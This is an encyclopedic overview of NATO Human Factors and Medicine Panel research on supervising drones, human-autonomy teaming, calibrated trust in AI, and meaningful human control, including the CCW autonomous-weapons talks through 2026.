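# NATO's Human Factors and Medicine Panel on trust in AI and human control of military systems

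## The panel and its early work on uncrewed vehicles, to 2012

The Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) Panel is one of the expert bodies through which NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) runs shared defence research. It covers the health, protection and performance of military personnel. Since 2002, successive HFM research groups have also studied how people can direct partly autonomous machines, at first uncrewed vehicles and later systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). The early groups treated this mainly as a problem of operator control, asking how many drones one person can manage and with what help from software. Later groups turned to human-autonomy teaming, in which people and machines share tasks as a team would, and to meaningful human control, the disputed requirement that people keep real influence over what a system does and answer for it.

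### How the shared research works

Most of the people who do this research work for someone other than NATO. NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024) describes a network of roughly 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts from government, industry and universities, who carry out nearly 400 activities at their nations' expense. NATO contributes a support office in Paris, a publication channel and a procedure for agreeing on topics. The Czech defence research institute VTÚSP tells prospective participants in *Navrhy novych aktivit NATO STO podzim 2024* (2024) that the STO does not award grants, and that joining is free but NATO rarely covers expenses.

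The way activities are funded affects which subjects are studied. A proposal needs the support of at least four nations before it can start, so a subject that interests only one or two defence ministries is not taken up, however important it is. The relevant panel must then endorse the proposal unanimously, and a full activity also needs the consent of the Science and Technology Board, the senior national officials who govern the STO.

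NATO has run joint research since 1952, when it created the Advisory Group for Aerospace Research and Development (AGARD). AGARD's own history, which covers the years to 1997, notes its merger with NATO's Defence Research Group into the Research and Technology Organization (RTO). The RTO began in 1998 with six panels, including the Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) Panel. According to NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* (2023), the allies decided to reform NATO's agencies at the 2010 Lisbon summit, and the RTO and the NATO Undersea Research Centre then became the present Science and Technology Organization (STO). The panel therefore predates the STO, and its early reports on drones carry the RTO's name.

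Recent documents use both "panel" and "committee" for the same bodies. NATO STO's *2023 Collaborative Programme of Work* lists "Panels" and a "Group", while the 2024 edition lists seven "Scientific and Technical Committees", made up of six panels and a modelling and simulation group. NATO STO's *2024 Highlights* counts eight, including a new panel on Technology and Science Incubation that was to start work in 2025. "Committee" is now the formal category, and "panel" remains the everyday name. RSU's *NATO Science & Technology organization*, an entry in a Latvian university's research records, lists the 56th HFM Panel meeting in Gothenburg in October 2025.

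The HFM Panel's mission, as reproduced in CSTS's *NATO Panel Meetings*, includes the physical, psychological and cognitive fit between personnel, technology, missions and environments. It also covers military medicine, leadership and organisational culture, so drones and AI are only one part of the panel's work.

Activities take several forms. An exploratory team is a small group that finds out whether an idea deserves a larger effort. A research task group then works on a specific problem for up to three years and normally publishes a technical report. Workshops bring in experts for intensive discussion of one topic, and a symposium is a larger conference with keynote addresses, talks and posters. Both publish proceedings, and the organisers may appoint an observer to write a technical evaluation report on what the meeting achieved. None of these publications states NATO policy. The board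 approves a topic and a team, but the conclusions are those of the experts who wrote them.

### One operator, several drones

Supervisory control lets one operator watch a stretch of border with four drones, for example. The operator cannot steer all four by hand, so he or she gives each drone an area to search and some limits, and the software does the flying. The operator watches the results, changes the plan when something unexpected happens and takes over if necessary.

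The level of automation is how much the software may do without the operator's approval. If a drone detects a lorry, its software might only show the picture. It might recommend following the lorry and wait for approval, or set off after it unless the operator objects within ten seconds. At the highest level, it would follow the lorry without involving the operator in the decision. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, note that some scales have up to ten levels and others four or five. Researchers also apply such scales separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a drone can be highly automated in finding lorries but have no freedom to decide what to do about them.

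While the operator studies the lorry, the other three drones keep flying. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on. It has three levels, rising from noticing the relevant facts to understanding them to predicting what will happen next. An operator may have every drone's fuel reading on the screen and still fail to predict that two of them must turn back at the same moment.

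Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice over other evidence. If the software labels a lorry as military, a busy operator is likely to agree, and if it misses a second lorry, the operator may never look for one. This weakens the common assurance that a person approves every important step, because approval gives little protection when the person has neither the time nor the independent information to disagree.

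Supervising vehicles from a distance adds further problems. The radio link adds delay and can fail. Limited bandwidth and sensor coverage give the operator what Draper and colleagues call a "keyhole perspective", a narrow view that can distort decisions. Automation can also be brittle, meaning that it follows rules fixed in advance and cannot cope with circumstances its designers did not foresee. Estimates published in 2007 suggested that one person could handle four or five vehicles, or as many as twelve under supervisory control. The estimates were based on the assumption that automation would handle routine navigation and motion, but bad weather or jamming can disrupt this for every vehicle at once.

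### HFM-078: a map of the problems

The research task group HFM-078, also numbered RTG-017, worked on these problems from 2002 to 2005. Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States took part. The group aimed for "force multiplication", or getting more military effect from the same number of people. Its report gives the example of moving from three operators for one vehicle to one operator for three vehicles. The group started from the view that no military vehicle is truly uninhabited, since an operator is always involved somewhere, and that any saving in personnel would depend on how well that operator could do the job.

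The group wrote about "uninhabited military vehicles" in general, though its most detailed examples concern aircraft. The problems it listed included the ratio of operators to vehicles. It wanted automation that could take on more or less of the work as conditions changed, and interoperability, so that crews from different services and countries could use each other's vehicles. Control stations needed software to help operators filter information and set priorities. The group also listed the operator's functional state, such as overload or fatigue, which a system might measure and respond to.

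Draper and colleagues argue that a person must make the final decision to engage a target, because irregular fighters mix with civilians and use deception, which makes it very difficult for an autonomous machine to tell them apart. Commanders may delegate responsibility for tasks to a computer, but people keep authority and accountability for that delegation. The report's preferred mechanism was Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), in which the operator and the computer work under contracts that limit what the computer may do. For instance, an operator might let a drone reroute around a storm on its own but require it to request permission before crossing a border.

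The rest of the report is hard to reconcile with that firm position. It presents swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, as a promising development, and describes a hypothetical swarm that loiters over enemy territory and destroys any surface-to-air missiles it finds. The drones would act within the "level of responsibility" that the operator had given them. It is hard to see where a human would decide to engage a particular target. The operator could be said to decide in advance, by authorising attacks on a type of target in a given area, but would then also have to make the judgements about civilians and deception before anyone had seen the scene.

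The report says drones need autonomy so that they can continue a mission within its rules of engagement despite jamming or other interference with communications. Its example of such a rule is that the operator must authorise the use of force. A drone that has lost its link can obey that rule only by holding fire, so military planners would have to accept that limit or relax the rule.

The group also quoted Air Chief Marshal Sir Brian Burridge, a senior British officer, who doubted that future international law would accept combat drones "controlled from 10 time zones away". That forecast now looks wrong, since armed forces went on to fly armed drones routinely from other continents. Burridge also worried that distance would cut commanders off from the people among whom they fight, a concern that does not depend on the forecast being right.

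*Augmenting the Force* was more cautious about the operator's daily work than its title might suggest. Automation changes the work without necessarily reducing the workload, and monitoring several automatic systems may take more mental effort than flying one by hand. The operator needs to know which mode the automation is in and what it will do next. Displays should also show the reasons for the machine's recommendation and let the operator assess the situation independently of it, which directly counters automation bias if the operator has time to do so.

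The group considered the handover of a vehicle between operators or stations one of the riskiest phases of operation. The two systems have to be synchronized, and the operator taking over should understand the situation at least as well as the one handing over. The group recommended agreeing on the procedure during mission planning, with tested checklists and regular training. It also complained that drone makers had no common layout for control stations, although cockpit designers had long used a standard arrangement for airspeed, altitude and heading. As a result, training on one drone was little help with the next. To keep their skills from fading, operators should sometimes do by hand what the automation normally does.

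HFM-078 was chiefly a review, and its recommendations rest mostly on its members' reading of research and experience with crewed aircraft. It reports one encouraging result on swarms. In a computer simulation, drones that communicated through "digital pheromones", an electronic counterpart of insect scent trails, clearly outperformed drones that did not act as a swarm. This was a constructive simulation, in which the people are simulated too, so the result is evidence about coordination between drones but not about whether a human supervisor could follow what they were doing. The report acknowledges that nobody had yet produced an integrated theory of how to combine people and automation.

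### HFM-170: fifteen demonstrations

The successor group, HFM-170, ran from 2007 to 2012 and concentrated on one person supervising several vehicles. Draper and van Breda explain in *Introduction* that the panel told the team to spend less time on research papers and more on working technology. The panel provided no extra money for this, so the members used trials that their own countries were already planning, and settled on 15 demonstrations in eight countries. They met about every six months, with each meeting planned around one or more of the demonstrations. Many of these were live tests with real vehicles in the air, on the ground or on water.

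For each demonstration, the host nation filled in a grid showing how much cooperation it wanted in planning, execution and analysis, and the other nations stated their interest on the same grid. At the low end, nations would do little more than exchange information and attend the trial. At a higher level, they would design similar trials so that they could compare data. At the highest level, they would pool resources for a joint trial, which the group did only once, in a demonstration by the Netherlands and the United States.

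The trials divided work between people and machines in quite different ways. HFM-078 had already outlined how approaches to this division had developed. In the oldest, engineers automated what they could and left the rest to people. A later approach assigned each task to whichever was better at it, person or machine. In the more recent approach, people and machines cooperate, and the division of work can change during the mission. HFM-170 drew up several candidate frameworks, hoping to fit all 15 demonstrations into one scheme, but this was difficult because the designs varied so much. The American DELCON project studied delegation, in which the operator assigns work to vehicles much as an officer would to subordinates. A French project examined how people and machines share authority, and a German one worked on "cognitive and cooperative automation" for crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying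 together. RoboLeader, another American project, gave intelligent software agents a supervisory role. Portugal tried to spread the workload of several drones across several operators.

The trials could be narrow and practical. In a Dutch demonstration, an operator used a remote vehicle to detect targets by sound. The demonstration compared three-dimensional audio that followed the operator's head movements, as if the operator were sitting in the vehicle, with a directional microphone that the operator aimed with a joystick. The comparison is relevant to a suggestion in HFM-078 that operators, who get almost all their information by sight, might understand a distant scene better if they could also hear or feel it.

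Trials chosen in this way are good evidence that a design can work outside the laboratory, but much weaker evidence about which design is best, because each country pursued its own aims with its own vehicles and tasks. The arrangement was a sensible response to the lack of funds, but it left no general answer to how many vehicles one person can safely supervise. The group presented its results at a workshop in Prague in May 2012, and NATO STO published the proceedings as *Supervisory Control of Multiple Uninhabited Systems* (2012).

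Draper and van Breda already expected vehicles that would "decide" some things independently of both the operator's input and the original mission plan, and they saw that operators would have to judge those decisions quickly. Supervisory control works best when the operator can check the machine against a known plan. Once a drone revises the plan itself, the operator must work out whether the change is a clever response or a mistake, perhaps for several drones at once. Both groups asked for interfaces through which operators could inspect and override the machine's reasoning, but they had no measure of how much inspection was enough, or of when an operator was right to trust the machine and attend to something else. HFM-247 would later treat that question as one of teamwork. PACT has a related weakness because its contracts require someone to list the tasks beforehand, and a machine that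 adapts will eventually do something that is not on the list.

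## Human-autonomy teaming and calibrated trust, 2014 to 2021

The next research task group, HFM-247, drew on the way people work together. Its 20 scientists from seven nations studied human-autonomy teaming, in which people and automated systems share information and intent as well as tasks. Under supervisory control, a drone that changes its route need only show the operator the new one. In a team, the software would also show its goal, why the old route no longer serves that goal, and how likely the new one is to work. The operator could then change the goal instead of only approving or rejecting the route.

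The group reviewed research on human teams, drew on ten technical activities in its member nations and tried to turn the results into reusable design patterns. *Human Autonomy Teaming* (Shively, 2017), a progress report to the group on NASA's contribution, lists shared goals, a shared language and shared situation awareness as requirements for teaming. The automation must also be able to explain itself and estimate its own confidence. Engineers have to build all of this into a machine, including much that people bring to a new team on their own.

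### How a teaming system divides the work

NASA's contribution came from civil aviation. In its research, one dispatcher on the ground followed up to 30 airliners and helped their pilots when something went wrong, much the same problem a drone operator has. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, describes the software at the centre of the work, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which recommends airports for an aircraft that has to divert. The planner rates each airport on factors such as weather, fuel, distance and the risks of approach and landing, then combines the ratings into an overall score. Its first version gave little indication of how it had weighed these factors.

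If a passenger falls seriously ill, the dispatcher selects the "medical emergency" play, one of 13 prepared plans. A play is a working agreement about who does what, and an on-screen checklist shows the dispatcher's tasks in white and the software's in blue. Selecting the play also makes the dispatcher's intent explicit and loads weights suited to the emergency, so medical facilities and arrival time count for more than other factors.

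The planner then shows the reasons for its ranking, which is what these researchers mean by transparency. In Brandt and colleagues' example, Cheyenne came first because it had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was farther from the airport. A table sets out these factors for each option in miles and plain descriptions, because pilots had found the planner's raw scores misleading. A dispatcher who thinks time in the air matters more than distance to hospital can move a slider to change the weights, run the planner again and see whether the ranking changes.

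Shively's model of the complete system places a software agent between the operator and the automation. The operator can ask the agent to compare two options, or ask "Why?" or "What if?". Its replies can include alternatives, predicted outcomes, the reasoning behind a recommendation and a confidence level. The agent also checks for risks to the current plan and follows rules of "etiquette" that account for the situation, such as the operator's time pressure. Etiquette mattered in practice in NASA's trial, where the voice announcements played over the speech of both the operator and the pilot.

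The "dynamically adjustable collaboration" in HFM-247's full title would let a busy operator hand a task to the software mid-mission and take it back later. This was the least developed part of what NASA tested. The plays were simple checklists, and Brandt and colleagues were still working on versions with branch points and varying levels of automation. NASA was also still programming its reusable agent in May 2017. The people in the trial therefore worked with plays, a table and sliders, and could not question the software freely.

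### What NASA's trial found

Four dispatchers and two airline pilots took part. Each received about three and a half hours of training and then worked through two 50-minute scenarios, one with the teaming features and one without. The order varied between participants. Each scenario called for about six diversions, for reasons such as bad weather, an open cargo door or a sick passenger. The planner ranked airports in both conditions, but without the teaming features participants had a paper checklist and could not see or adjust the weights.

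All six preferred the teaming version, with an average rating of 8.5, where 9 was the strongest possible preference. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, by Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, examined what the same six people did, using cameras on the displays to record where they looked. The table combines their timings with the ratings from Brandt and colleagues and the workload figures from Shively. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the features had no effect.

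| Measure (average) | With teaming features | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own choice of diversion (1 to 9) | 7.83 | 6.33 | .01 |
| Acceptability of the planner's recommendations (1 to 9) | 6.67 | 5.33 | .12 |
| Willingness to rely on a recommendation without hesitation (1 to 9) | 5.67 | 5.17 | .41 |
| Workload during the scenario (1 to 5) | 1.7 | 2.3 | .07 |
| Seconds per change of flight plan | 101.2 | 63.7 | .026 |
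| of which looking at the planner | 53.6 | 27.5 | .009 |
| of which looking at the traffic map | 38.0 | 20.7 | .10 |
| of which looking at other displays | 9.6 | 15.5 | .06 |

The participants felt less burdened and more confident, but they took over 50% longer to change a flight plan. They spent the extra time on the planner and the map. Moving the sliders took up only some of it, since people who didn't move them still looked at the planner for about 42 seconds. Five of the six adjusted the weight for distance when a fire broke out in an aircraft lavatory, but in each of three other emergencies only one or two people changed any weights.

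Slower decisions might be better if people used the time to think about the recommendation. Strybel and colleagues raised this possibility but did not measure whether the chosen airports were better. They had also suggested that the time operators spent on other displays might indicate how much they were verifying the planner's advice. That time fell by more than a third. With six participants, the fall could be due to chance, or it could mean that the planner had gathered the necessary information in one place. But a fall would also be expected if a more persuasive display made people check less, and the rise in confidence does not rule that out.

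The two accounts of the trial also differ on how transparent the system was without its teaming features. Brandt and colleagues write that the map displayed reasoning statements for the recommended airport in both conditions, but Strybel and colleagues show only the airport's information broadcast in the condition without teaming features. If the first account is right, the trial compared more explanation with less, and provides little evidence about the effect of having any explanation at all. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, NASA's chapter for the HFM-247 report, Shively (2017) treats the trial as a proof of concept that suggests potential advantages and disadvantages of teaming.

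NASA planned a further simulation with twelve pilots for June 2017, but its design would make the effect of teaming harder to isolate. Pilots in the comparison condition would have paper checklists and no planner, so any improvement could come from the planner's recommendations rather than from teaming.

### Design patterns

A design pattern describes a recurring problem and a solution that other engineers can reuse. A teaming pattern might specify who can give instructions to whom, what information passes between them and who acts if the operator does not respond. Shively presented NASA's patterns as diagrams with text. One diagram for airline operations showed a software agent on board with the pilot, a set of tools for the operator on the ground, and what passed between the aircraft, the ground operation and air traffic control. Shively, Brandt and colleagues used such patterns in *Application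 of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)* to think about flying airliners with smaller crews.

The patterns were meant to let a designer of drone control stations, for example, start from one that had worked elsewhere. HFM-247 did not achieve this. It concluded that the patterns needed more research and made six proposals for further work.

Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, write in *Designing by Degree* (2026) that it remains difficult to build a coherent set of patterns. They designed three for an operator supervising several uncrewed boats. In the first, the software proposes tasks and the operator selects among them. In the second, the operator sets goals and the software chooses and starts the tasks. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that grew steadily more urgent, and did not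 prefer either one throughout. The researchers then combined the two into a third pattern, which two more experts evaluated.

In the combined pattern, the software gathers and interprets information largely on its own. It carries out routine manoeuvres without asking, but it only proposes actions that are critical to safety or likely to escalate a conflict, and waits for approval. This division is sensible and fits the experts' view that the right level of automation differs between stages of a decision. However, the researchers warn that operators may lose track of who is in control, and that heavy automation in the early stages can lead to over-reliance later. An operator who approves a strike on a boat has not exercised much judgement if the software alone decided that the boat was hostile.

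The detailed specification weakens the design's main safeguard by letting a "human-approved" action go ahead either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown expires. If the countdown expires, nobody has approved the action, and the operator may have agreed with it or may have been looking at another boat. The design is still a concept and four experts are too few to show how often that would happen, but the example shows why patterns need testing under load before anyone reuses them.

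### The case for interdependence

In October 2018, the HFM Panel held HFM-300, a symposium for the wider field, in Southsea, England, with more than 160 participants. Participants heard the case for using autonomy to work with people instead of replacing them. That case is stronger when people and machines fail in different circumstances. Shively (2021), in *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*, points out that brittle automation needs a person near the limits of what it can handle. The case is weaker for tasks in which the person would make the same mistakes as the machine or could not step in quickly enough.

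Another argument made at the symposium was for designing around interdependence instead of allocating functions. Function allocation, the older approach described by HFM-078, assigns each task to a person or a machine. Designing for interdependence means asking what each needs from the other to do its part. NASA's trial illustrates the difference. In both conditions the software ranked airports and the dispatcher chose one, so a chart of functions would look almost identical for the two systems. The systems differed in how much the dispatcher could learn about the ranking and influence it.

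This also shows why a simple level of automation can describe a system poorly. Two drones might both need permission before following a lorry, but one might give its operator a picture, a reason and a minute to think, and the other only a flashing button. The drawback of interdependence is that coordination takes up people's attention. NASA's slower flight-plan changes may be an example of this. Such a delay would be more serious for someone facing an incoming missile than for someone diverting an airliner.

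Another warning at HFM-300 was that teaming can itself lead to over-dependence. Operators have few reasons to consult other sources when a system gives fluent explanations and usually good advice. Transparency helps only if the explanation exposes the machine's mistakes, and a well-presented explanation of a wrong answer may make that answer more convincing.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

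Calibrated trust matches what a system can do in a given situation, so that people rely on it only when they should. Shively presented this as a main benefit of teaming, arguing that transparency lets people trust a system more when appropriate and less when not. Trust was also the first concern that a later HFM workshop, HFM-322, identified.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the system's recommendation. An operator may distrust a missile-warning system but still rely on it because there is no time to do anything else. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, distinguishes how well a system performs from how well people think it performs. Too much trust leads to misuse,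 in which people defer to the machine when they should not, and too little leads to disuse.

A hypothetical example shows how always relying on a classifier, software that sorts images into categories, can cancel its benefit. Suppose a person working alone identifies vehicles correctly 75% of the time. The classifier is right 90% of the time in the conditions in which its makers tested it and 60% of the time in new ones. If the person always relies on it, accuracy rises by 15 percentage points in the tested conditions and falls by the same amount in new ones. If the two sets of conditions are equally common, overall accuracy stays at 75%.

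Moderate trust does not solve this. If the person follows the classifier at random half the time, overall accuracy is still 75%. Accuracy improves when the person knows which condition applies. A person who relies on the classifier only in tested conditions would be right 82.5% of the time, and one who recognises the conditions correctly in four cases out of five would be right 79.5% of the time. Calibration therefore depends partly on information about the surroundings, such as whether the classifier has been trained or tested in snow, which a general instruction to trust the machine more or less cannot supply. The example treats all errors as equally serious, which would matter a great deal if one kind of mistake meant firing on civilians.

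The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) contributed a paper on trust calibration to the 2021 conference of the STO's System Analysis and Studies (SAS) Panel. In a later journal article, *Trusting machine intelligence*, FFI's Michael Mayer (2023) describes calibration as something people do constantly, evaluating a machine and granting it an appropriate level of trust as the context changes. Mayer divides military AI into data analysis, autonomous systems and software that supports commanders' decisions, and argues that the potential consequences of misplaced trust increase in that order.

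Mayer adds that trust accumulates across these uses. A commander who accepts an AI-generated plan also depends on the autonomous vehicles that will carry it out and on the software that processed their sensor data. In another invented example, if three such layers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73% of the time. This dependence somewhat weakens the ranking of the three uses by risk, because an error in data analysis, which may look like the safest use of AI, can pass unnoticed into decisions with much higher stakes.

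Mayer expects that forces will be able to retrain whole swarms by uploading new software "with a few keystrokes". An operator whose trust is based on months of experience with the previous version may then trust the drones too much or too little, even though they look the same.

### Measuring whether trust is calibrated

To test calibration, researchers need to know when the machine is wrong. NASA's second simulation, under way in May 2017, included deliberate errors. Its design called for 24 participants to handle five scenarios with six aircraft each. In the second and fourth scenarios, the planner gave a poor recommendation for the last aircraft, and an apology appeared at the start of the next scenario. The error was attributed either to the planner's own miscalculation or to an out-of-date airport broadcast. Half the participants received only this explanation, while the other half also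 read that the problem was fixed and that the planner would do better. The researchers planned to record how long participants took to decide, whether they accepted the planner's recommendations, and how much they reported trusting it.

This separates trust from reliance, which the first trial had done only in part. But every participant received some form of apology, so the study could compare apologies but not show whether any of them worked better than no apology. It also focused on recovering trust, which is desirable only if the fault really has gone, and "The bug has been fixed" would presumably reassure people just as well if it were false.

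Later work dealt more directly with weapons. In 2023 the US Department of Defense set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the center's work on armaments. Mezzacappa's team, from the US Army's DEVCOM Armaments Center, collected qualitative and quantitative measures of trust from more than 80 soldiers.

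Mezzacappa and colleagues created a survey specifically for AI weapon systems. During exercises with real equipment, they also recorded possible problems in how the soldiers and the systems worked together. The soldiers took part in table-top exercises, force-on-force exercises, simulations and events at which engineers integrated equipment.

The team also used information from a live exercise to build a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems. This is a promising way to study calibration, because researchers can repeat a situation and control when the simulated weapon makes a mistake. A survey shows how much soldiers trust a weapon, but to tell whether they trust it too much, researchers must compare the answers with the weapon's performance in the same conditions and with the soldiers' decisions to use or override it.

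NATO has also surveyed the wider subject of teaming. IEEE IDEaS's *International Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS) Symposium Agenda* (2025) lists a presentation of a "NATO 2025 Human-Autonomy Teaming Survey Report" by Joseph Geeseman, a US Navy officer. Geeseman earlier co-chaired NATO's Human-Autonomy Teaming Specialist Committee, according to IEEE IDEaS's *IDEaS 2024 Schedule* (2024). The 2025 agenda also lists a Ukrainian colonel's talk on working with uncrewed aircraft in battle, where jamming, fatigue and frequent equipment changes could make trust much harder to calibrate than in a simulator.

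## Meaningful human control becomes a design problem, 2016 to 2021

An operator with well-calibrated trust knows when to doubt a machine, but that doubt is of little use if there is no time to stop the machine. Meaningful human control concerns the operator's ability to act on the doubt. The HFM Panel took the term from diplomats and campaigners, who had been arguing about it for several years.

### A term from the weapons debate

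Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, with putting the idea at the centre of the debate on autonomous weapons. Earlier documents had mentioned human control, but Article 36 argued that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. The focus on individual attacks matters because a commander who approves a month of drone operations controls them in some sense, but may know nothing about the lorry that a drone destroys in the third week.

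The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons have been on its agenda since 2013. In 2016, the member states decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Talking about human control let the delegates make progress without first agreeing on what makes a weapon autonomous, and endorse the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what "meaningful" means.

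One influential reading of meaningful human control requires the operator to make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. It also requires that the weapon be properly designed and tested, and the operator properly trained. Part of the purpose is to prevent an accountability gap, in which a weapon strikes the wrong people and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

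The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a broader account in 2018. They require a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, such as a commander's duty to spare civilians. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and accepts moral responsibility for it. On this account, a system can be under control when nobody is steering it. A tired operator who approves each step without understanding any of them may not be enough to keep it under control.

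*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* divides control into awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. Weaponeering means choosing a weapon and its settings for a particular target. Several of these support one another, because an operator who understands the weapon and limits where it operates can better predict what it will do. A missile that homes in on radar signals is fairly predictable over open sea, but much less so near a busy civilian airport.

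Critics of the term "meaningful human control" complain that it is vague and that it emphasizes control over carrying out human intentions. The United States has preferred to speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and told the CCW in 2018 that machines should above all carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. This objection has some merit. A pilot who drops an unguided bomb by hand controls the release completely, but a guided weapon may come much closer to hitting only what the pilot meant to hit. However, "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", so the American wording does not fix the vagueness.

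In *"Meaningful Human Control" and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, Hälterlein and Weber draw on feminist science and technology studies to reject the idea, held by opponents of autonomous weapons, that meaningful human control can secure human autonomy in dealing with them. As in the Dutch design for uncrewed boats, software that sorts and interprets the information has already shaped the operator's choice, and a stricter approval procedure would not change that.

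The law of war already depends on standards that require judgement, so vagueness alone is a weaker objection to meaningful human control than it may seem. One such standard is that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Armed forces apply that rule through training, legal advice and past cases. Meaningful human control had no such body of practice in 2016, and writing the phrase into a treaty would not have created one.

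### The campaign for binding rules

States and campaigners who want a treaty argue that voluntary principles will not hold once one side believes that faster weapons will win a war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, called for new binding rules in May 2021. It wanted states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, along with effective human supervision. These limits turn a general demand for control into requirements that an engineer or a commander can check.

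Austria hosted an online conference on safeguarding human control in September 2021, a month before the HFM Panel's own workshop on the subject. Acheson and Pytlak (2021) describe discussions of human dignity and of unintended legal, ethical and security consequences in *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban*. Better engineering cannot fully meet the objection about dignity, because someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill a person will still believe it if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

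The CCW had still not settled the matter when its member states met for the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's main committees, had proposed completing a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years. A group of seven countries had asked for a faster schedule, with 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

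During the conference, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, so a large majority cannot overrule a few opponents. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) names the United States among the countries that opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

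The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. As 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the experts will continue drafting rules until 2028, but the states did not agree to start negotiating a protocol. The experts are to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are defensible, because the group now has a mandate to draft an instrument, but its members have not decided whether it will be binding, even after 13 years on the agenda.

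### HFM-ET-178 changes the question

The exploratory team HFM-ET-178 treated control as something to build into a system and then test. It defined meaningful human control as the ability to make timely, informed choices that influence AI-based systems and enable "the best possible operational outcome". To have this control, a person needs freedom of choice and enough understanding of the system and the situation.

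A designer can examine each part of the definition. A choice is not timely if a warning appears two seconds before impact and the operator needs ten to read it. It is not informed if the display leaves out the reason for a recommendation. An operator who can only approve an attack, because rejecting it would leave the unit without defence, has very little freedom of choice. NASA's dispatchers, who could change the planner's weights and choose another airport, come much closer to meeting the definition than an operator facing a countdown.

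The reference to the best operational outcome is questionable because control and good results are different things. A person can make a free, timely and informed choice that turns out badly, and a machine that nobody could have stopped may happen to do well. If designers judge control by results, they could remove people from any decision that software makes more accurately and call what is left meaningful control. The reference still makes sense for a military organisation, which wants control to improve its work and not just to satisfy lawyers.

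The HFM groups study how to design, test and train for human control across all military AI, including software that plans supply routes or recommends troop movements, while the CCW discusses what the law should forbid or require of weapons. The HFM groups' wider scope adds reasons for wanting control. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a later HFM paper, lists performance, resilience and safety alongside legality and ethical commitments. For example, an officer might need to overrule supply-planning software because a bridge has collapsed, even if no legal question is involved.

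The two debates depend on each other more than their separate institutions suggest. If a treaty required meaningful control, someone would still have to work out what that meant for the buttons, displays and training of a particular weapon. Design research can show that operators of a given system notice most of its errors in time, but it cannot establish whether that is enough when the errors kill people, or whether anyone should build the weapon.

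Jurriaan van Diggelen, who co-chaired the workshop that followed HFM-ET-178, wrote a research summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that argues for more practical work. The summary begins with a 2021 UN report suggesting that a drone in Libya's civil war may have chosen its targets entirely on its own. Van Diggelen argues that a principle of human control can be effective only with more detailed standards for analysis, design and evaluation.

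### The Berlin workshop

The workshop, HFM-322, took place in Berlin from 25 to 27 October 2021. It covered six themes and illustrated them with scenarios. One theme was adversaries, who may try to disrupt people's control over a system as well as the system itself. The workshop's evaluator found five recurring concerns, the first of which was trust.

The keynote speakers were Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, and Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law. Neither accepted that simply having a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an action before the system takes it, ensures control. Their published work suggests quite different alternatives.

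In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings argued for meaningful human certification instead of meaningful human control. People are slow and make mistakes under pressure, so involving a person in a fast decision may not improve it. Developers should instead have to show, through rigorous testing, that an autonomous weapon performs better than people would in similar circumstances. This moves human judgement to an earlier stage, when there is time to think. The weakness of this approach is that an enemy will try to create circumstances that the testers did not consider.

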